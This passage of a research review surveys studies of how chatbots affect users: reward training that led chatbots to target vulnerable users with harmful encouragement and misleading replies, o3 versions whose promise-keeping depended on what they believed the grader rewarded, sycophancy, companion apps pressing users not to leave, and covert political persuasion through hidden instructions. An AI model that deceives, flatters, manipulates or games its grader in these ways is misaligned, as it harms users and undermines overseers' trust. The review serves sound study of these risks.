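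The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the behaviour did not depend on optimising over long interactions. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the exploitable users and advise the rest properly, because this earns the most approval. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users reward good advice and 20 reward encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice earns 980 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone earns 20, and one that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 1,000. Targeting the minority therefore gains a little approval without losing any from the other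 users.

The harmful behavior is also hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but these tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Nearly all the conversations in a random sample would also have been fine.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but still misled users with questions, which the filter detected less easily than false statements. After a booking failed, for example, the chatbot would ask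 whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Their experiment therefore shows that a chatbot will exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to cause the problem, and that testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. This is a fair defence of the general point, but the likely scale of the problem remains unknown.

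Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with an AI model playing each participant. On average, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real people did. But a simulated user that held its own conversations picked the same favourite as its human counterpart only 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users therefore seem adequate for studying what people like on average, but much less reliable for studying the individual differences that targeting depends on. They also placed less value than real people did on a chatbot that acted like a friend, so a simulation could underestimate the temptation.

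Later work with real people has confirmed part of the 2024 result. Training on human approval made chatbots more flattering in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and it produced an unintended trick in Meta AI. The evidence that chatbots learn to target vulnerable users is weaker. The existing models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed more when they had a profile of the user, which is one part of targeting, but they did not learn to pick out people who reward harm. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on each person's own ratings also added little. People chose the personalised model's first reply 31.8% of the time and chose the first reply of a model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, a difference that could be chance. But if 2% of the population were exploitable, an experiment with 530 people would include only about ten such users, so it might not detect targeting.

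### Learning what the grader wants

Meta AI said goodbye too often because training had made certain high-scoring phrases more likely, much as rewarding a pigeon with grain makes it peck more. This did not require the model to have any idea of what a reward is. But a capable model might also learn to work out what earns a high score from its grader, the system that scores its replies, and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this *reward-seeking*. Not all reward hacking comes from reward-seeking, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly well if it believes that good behaviour scores highest.

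Because of this, ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but later could not finish its task without it.

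The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. For an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

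These versions had no safety training and were not the o3 that users talked to. The tasks also involved coding and honesty, not flattery, and the grader's preferences often conflicted with the users'. So the experiment does not show that chatbots flatter people to earn reward. A chatbot that did would be hard to test for sycophancy, because it would stop flattering whenever the grader appeared to prefer honesty.

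## Flattery, companionship and attachment: what chatbots do to their users

A chatbot that learns to flatter people may do them little harm, since most people can enjoy a compliment and forget it. Several large experiments have tested whether flattery and friendliness matter by measuring what happens to users afterwards, for example in their quarrels, friendships and moods.

### Social reward hacking

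*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines *social reward hacking* as an AI's use of social cues to shape what users want or perceive, in a way that earns the AI short-term reward at the expense of the users' long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a good rating or more personal information. The term combines two older ideas, reward hacking and social engineering. A standard example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social engineering, a fraudster wins someone's trust to get at their money or data.

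One example is sycophancy. A chatbot that praises people because praise earns approval may give them worse advice or a distorted view of themselves. Another is emotional pressure not to leave. Chatbots on the companion app Replika have urged users not to delete the app, and the company's chief executive once asked how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you".

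Chatbots can have these effects without anyone intending them, and much of the attachment comes from users themselves. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules and had no reward to maximise. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

The definition has two parts, which need separate evidence. The behaviour must earn reward, and it must harm the user in the long run. A friendly chatbot that people like and that benefits them does not meet the definition.

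### After a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects people in conflict with someone. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these people were in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

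The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a flattering model that endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half talked to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model felt about 1 point more in the right than the other group and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

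Flattery also did well on the kind of measure companies use. People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement either, so the effect seems to have come from the agreement itself.

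This is good evidence that flattery earns reward, but its harm to users is less certain. In the live conversations, people discussed their own quarrels, and some of them were presumably in the right. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 1-point difference therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. For example, criticism could have lowered people's ratings by 0.7 points while flattery raised them by only 0.3.

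Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering model did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than one with the neutral model. This suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving model, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result outright, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

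### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, participants either talked every other day to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about matters such as careers and relationships, or had no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to turn to the chatbot and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

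They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think that friends compared less favourably with the flattering chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group this gap was only 0.13. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not randomise the gap itself, so something else could explain why it was linked to lower satisfaction.

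A drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. But a company that watched only its chatbot's ratings would never notice the drop, because people felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot, found it more helpful, and felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed.

In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The other 45% preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them.

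### A month with warm and cold chatbots

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which varied a chatbot's warmth in measured amounts.

Their chatbot was a version of Llama 3.1, an open model. Such a model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. From these they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when it is added to the activations in one layer:

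new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The name refers to steering the model, not the user. When λ (lambda) is 1, the chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. When λ is 0, it is the ordinary model, and when λ is −1, it is formal and impersonal. The trial also used values of 0.5 and −0.5.

Telling a model to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while that of the model with the steering vector shifted by less than 0.25. However, flattery increased along with warmth. As λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%, so the trial can't separate the effects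 of warmth from those of flattery.

The participants were 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census in age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of chatbot warmth and a type of topic, either personal and emotional matters or debates about UK policy. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

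After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people liking the cold models more. They found the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

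Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People with warm models were about 6 points sadder on average. Sadness increased over the month in every group, and faster with the warm models. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not have been building steadily. People also felt less and less understood by the chatbot over the month, and this decline was faster with the warm models too.

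At the end, participants could leave at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. About 44% stayed. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

### Why the warmest model was not the most attaching

Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were lower at 1. An earlier test with 297 people makes it unlikely that the chatbot had simply become incoherent at the higher setting. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people are said to feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. The comparison is still a conjecture, but a chatbot that gushes, or talks about a life it has not had, may go further than people will accept from a machine.

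This differs from addiction to drugs, which usually become more habit-forming at higher doses. It doesn't offer users much protection, though, because a company that chose the version people liked best would end up near the level at which they became most attached. Commercial models were already moving toward that level. The researchers had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the trial's chatbot would be at a λ of 0.28.

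### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues also looked for the separation between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. They estimated whether each participant's liking (ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and wanting (sadness at parting) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
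| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the group that resembles people becoming dependent. But this figure is not a rate of addiction, because it counts even a slight fall in liking and includes people who had spent the month discussing policy with a cold chatbot.

The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative. The researchers estimated that giving people a warm model instead of a cold one would lead one more person in every 23 to show this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Emotional topics had an effect of the same size compared with political ones. People who had both a warm model and emotional topics showed one extra case per 11 people compared with those who had neither, or about 9 percentage points. Companion app users have both, and may well talk for much longer than ten minutes a day.

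Warm models also changed what people wanted and believed. After the month, people who had talked to them rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had talked to cold models. They also rated the chatbot 14 points more like a friend and were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. Because people were randomly assigned their model, the increased wish for AI companionship is a preference shift in the strict sense, and it benefits anyone who sells companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

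### No gain in health from warmth

Before and after the trial, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Warm and cold models led to the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05). Social health was 0.04 SD better with warm models, though this could be due to chance. People's mood improved slightly more after a conversation with a warm model, but this advantage shrank over the month. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy.

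These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot, so they would show no difference if warm and cold models had both made people happier by the same amount. To measure the effect of a month of use, Kirk and colleagues used a second study, in which 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and returned a month later. Compared with them, people who had talked about policy for a month had better emotional health, and people who had talked about their feelings had about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better.

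But nobody was randomly assigned to one study or the other. People who sign up for daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, and different kinds of people may drop out. The same problem affects the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Sadness at parting was not randomly assigned either, and its link with wanting AI companionship in future may exist because people who already wanted a companion were sadder to lose one.

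The trial shows the first part of social reward hacking quite well, because warmth earned higher ratings and made people want more of it. On the second part, harm to users, it found no harm to the average person's health from warmth within a month, but also no benefit that would justify the attachment.

### Memory and heavy use

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues had expected people to form closer relationships with chatbots that learned about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the second group's had a profile of each person from a questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day. People clearly noticed the personalisation,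 but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt.

The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells personalised AI, but the four-week trial supports their findings. In that trial, memory had no effect on how much people enjoyed the chatbot, though it made them see it as slightly more like a friend. People rated the warm models as more personalised than the cold ones by 13 points out of 100, even when the chatbot had no memory. Repetition and warmth may be enough to make a chatbot feel familiar. Five days is also a short time for a chatbot to build up knowledge of someone that another chatbot could not easily replace.

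After those five days, people whose chatbot had either a memory or no personal information were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces a friend less easily. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from talking to an AI and how much from other causes, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

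In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot and kinds of conversation, and found no significant effects of either. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes, but they may have been struggling already. The study can't show whether heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because it did not randomly assign how long people talked.

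### Apps that resist a goodbye

A reply that keeps a user talking after she says goodbye increases engagement immediately. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, with a GPT model playing the user. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye and kept talking.

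A simulated user can't feel guilty, so these responses show what the apps do but not how it affects people. They also don't show whether the tactics came from training or from somebody writing a clingy character. Training on users' reactions doesn't always make a chatbot clingy, since the version of Meta AI trained on heart reactions said goodbye too often.

Some emotional pressure on users is clearly designed into the product. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), people who try to delete their Character.AI account see an automatic message warning that they will lose "the love we shared". The message is fixed, so it did not come from a model learning what works on users. A law could ban such a message much more easily than it could ban a habit that a model picked up in training.

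### What people gain

Trickery by companies is not the only reason people turn to chatbots for comfort. In the year before the four-week trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app made for companionship.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Eight of the participants also kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started using chatbots for work or study and moved on to personal problems without noticing. One could not afford $200 for therapy. Another said that having somewhere to talk "felt a lot less lonely", and a third felt judged by people but not by the chatbot. Some also said that they had become dependent, or that the chatbot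 only repeated their own side of the story, but they kept using it because they had nowhere better to go. One said they would rather have talked to a person.

These accounts are evidence of a benefit that most of the experiments could not detect. If a woman would otherwise talk to nobody, comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one does little to help her decide whether to use it. A sample of the general population also includes many people who have no loneliness to relieve. But interviews with regular users leave out anyone who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped, and they can't show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

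Other research also suggests that the benefits are real but limited. Vecchione and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots designed for mental health reduced symptoms of depression, but company employees ran several of these studies, and the results may not apply to general chatbots. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions could improve users' mental health while harming their real relationships. Both effects were stronger when people interacted with the companion through augmented reality instead of text. This would fit the finding that flattered users felt better after each conversation but less satisfied with other people. Two studies of the same companion could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one measured only mood and the other only friendships.

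### Delusions and crises

News reports and lawsuits describe far more serious harm. Some are about users who developed delusions during long conversations or young people who died by suicide. Such cases can show that something is possible and how a conversation went wrong, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have been safe without the chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues cite case-based research in which chatbots presented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages, but researchers examined those conversations because of what had happened in them, and the rate in ordinary conversations may be very different.

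The experiments can't show how often serious harm occurs. Participants in the four-week trial had a button for reporting harm, and they pressed it only for technical problems. Even if none of the roughly 2,000 participants came to serious harm, the true rate over four weeks could be as high as about 1 in 670 by the usual statistical standard. As with feeds, harm too rare for an experiment to detect could still affect thousands of people, because companion services have hundreds of millions of users. The trial also limited people to short, supervised conversations, whereas a person in crisis may talk to a chatbot alone for hours.

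## Persuasion: how far a conversation with an AI moves beliefs and actions

A flattering chatbot mostly confirms what people already think, but a chatbot can also argue against their views on behalf of whoever writes its instructions. Researchers have measured how much such arguments change people's opinions, political actions and purchases, mostly by paying participants to talk with a chatbot.

### The standard experiment

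In most of this research, participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Researchers then compare them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. The conversations lasted about nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

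AI seems to persuade people more through conversation than through a written message. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people 10.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges over a generic message, but the Hackenburg study had a larger sample, which makes a difference of this size easier to detect.

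### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table shows how persuasive the chatbots were without each change, and how many points the change added.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main stage of training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
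| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, for companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than Grok-3, which probably used about twelve times as much computing power.

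The reward model in this experiment predicted how far a reply would change the person's mind, unlike the ones that companies use to make chatbots pleasing. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose among them. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might refuse to help.

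Personalisation added surprisingly little to persuasion, given how much people have worried about political messages tailored to each voter. Even training on people's age, politics and reasons for their views added at most a point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring. If the same arguments work about equally well on most people, information about the user would do little to make a chatbot more persuasive.

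Facts seemed to matter more. Chatbots told to use evidence were more persuasive than those told to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of such claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study's conditions.

Later models don't all fit this pattern. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on leading models from 2025. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more, but conversations that urged the user to act, such as by calling a representative, did. The study did not randomise these features, and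 a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a call to somebody it has already convinced. The study also covered only two issues, but its results are enough to doubt that adding facts will make every model more persuasive.

### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the chatbots' claims in the 2025 experiments accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

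Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of 22.5 checkable claims), compared with about one (16% of 5.6) for the average chatbot in the study.

The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models further to imitate conversations that had worked well raised accuracy by about 5 points without changing persuasiveness. So a company could probably make its chatbot more truthful without losing much influence, if it measured both.

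Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

### Votes, petitions and campaign videos

People may be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have hardly thought about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this remained a month later. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were over 10 points. Even the smaller effect is large for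 an election, since a realistic estimate for political advertising is less than one percentage point of the vote.

Most of the change in opinion came from voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, while chatbots had little effect on people who already supported their candidate. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to the facts.

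A conversation can persuade people who already support a cause to act on it, even if their opinions don't change. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also raised the share who donated to the organisation behind the petition, by 11.3 and 6.1 points in the two studies.

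The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did.

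The researchers conclude that earlier results on opinions may be weak evidence about behaviour. Across 15 versions of the conversation, they found almost no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on behaviour, but with so few versions, their data are also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. Signing a petition is also easier than, say, changing one's vote.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with human campaigning. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. However, the chatbots had more time to persuade, typically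 writing over 600 words, several times what anyone can say in a minute. The study also did not test a human advocate who could answer back. It shows that chatbots can outperform a standard campaign advertisement once somebody is talking to them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to discuss a particular issue, which people don't have to do in ordinary use. A chatbot can discuss politics only when the subject comes up, or it can bring it up unprompted, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

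Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot waits. They built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one.

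The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group of 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else chatted about autumn.

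The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation. Someone who asked about budgeting after losing a job might get ordinary advice followed by a remark that a basic income would help people in her position. If a closing paragraph about basic income sounded forced, a second model deleted it before the user saw it.

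The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. It is also a policy an AI company might want to promote, since people in the industry have proposed it as a response to job losses from AI.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
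| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |

An effect of 0.36 SD would put the average person ahead of about 64% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.034 SD ahead of about 51%. The covert effect was small and only just statistically significant, and weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

The results of the open conversation closely match those of the earlier experiments. A change of 0.49 on a five-point scale is about 12% of the scale's range, similar to the 9 or 10 points that Hackenburg and colleagues usually found. The 21 points in the last row are similar to the results of Chen and colleagues, who also counted people as either supporting a policy or not. The effect of persuasion therefore appears about twice as large when researchers count how many people changed sides as when they measure how far people moved.

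### Reach and acceptance

Covert persuasion can fail because people never see the argument or because it doesn't convince them. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to see a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to everybody's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

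If the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never met the argument, then:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. (This is less than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not take the assigned side.) The effect on those reached was therefore about 0.07 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51).

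If low reach had been the only problem, the people who met the covert argument would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between the two kinds of persuasion. The remaining factor of five comes from how little the covert argument moved the people who met it, and is quite uncertain because the effect on them could be anywhere from zero to 0.14 SD.

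One likely reason is that the covert conversations covered basic income more briefly. The sentences that named it came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A passing remark also gives the user no reason to think the question through.

The two effects were also measured at different times. The survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some people had met the covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated covert effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall estimate. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as that of the conversations with GPT-4o, it would also be about 0.14 SD after a month. Much of the gap in acceptance might therefore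 close with time. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

They also found that people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded, although the third with the most openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.8. This is weak evidence that extra conversations don't persuade people further. If each conversation added equally to the overall effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

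### What the users noticed

Although this chatbot was cautious, people in the covert group were more likely than those with the ordinary version to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). But they did not trust it any less or send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, and the study was too short to show whether they would stop using it.

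Users would probably like a chatbot less if it argued more forcefully. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to covert arguments and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instructions. They scored both sets of replies with a reward model that predicts what users will like, and the covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. Training a chatbot on users' approval would therefore steer it away from open argument, at least with users who had asked about something else.

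Suspicion can also make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it changed their minds less when they thought it was politically biased.

### How much a determined company could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that the standard experiments overstate the danger to democracy. Their own study also made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because they paid people to have ten conversations a week, picked an issue on which people held weak opinions, and added features to create openings for persuasion. Yet only about 0.7% of conversations on their service were about the 2026 midterm elections, a few weeks before the vote. Anthropic found a similar share, 0.5%, in American conversations with Claude. People who do bring up politics are probably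 the most interested in it, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

But a company that cared less about being caught could do more. The experiment covered one issue for eight weeks, using a deliberately mild instruction and models not specially trained to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have put them on guard. The company would also control the whole product. Without the changes to the home page and the daily digest, the researchers would have needed about 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

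In an earlier test on the same service, researchers paid participants to discuss social media and secretly gave half of them a chatbot that argued it was good for mental health. The other half got a balanced chatbot. The slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 SD, with 0.10 SD remaining after three weeks and almost nothing after nine. This suggests that the effect of a hidden slant depends a lot on whether the subject comes up, and that it can work reasonably well when users are already discussing the subject at length.

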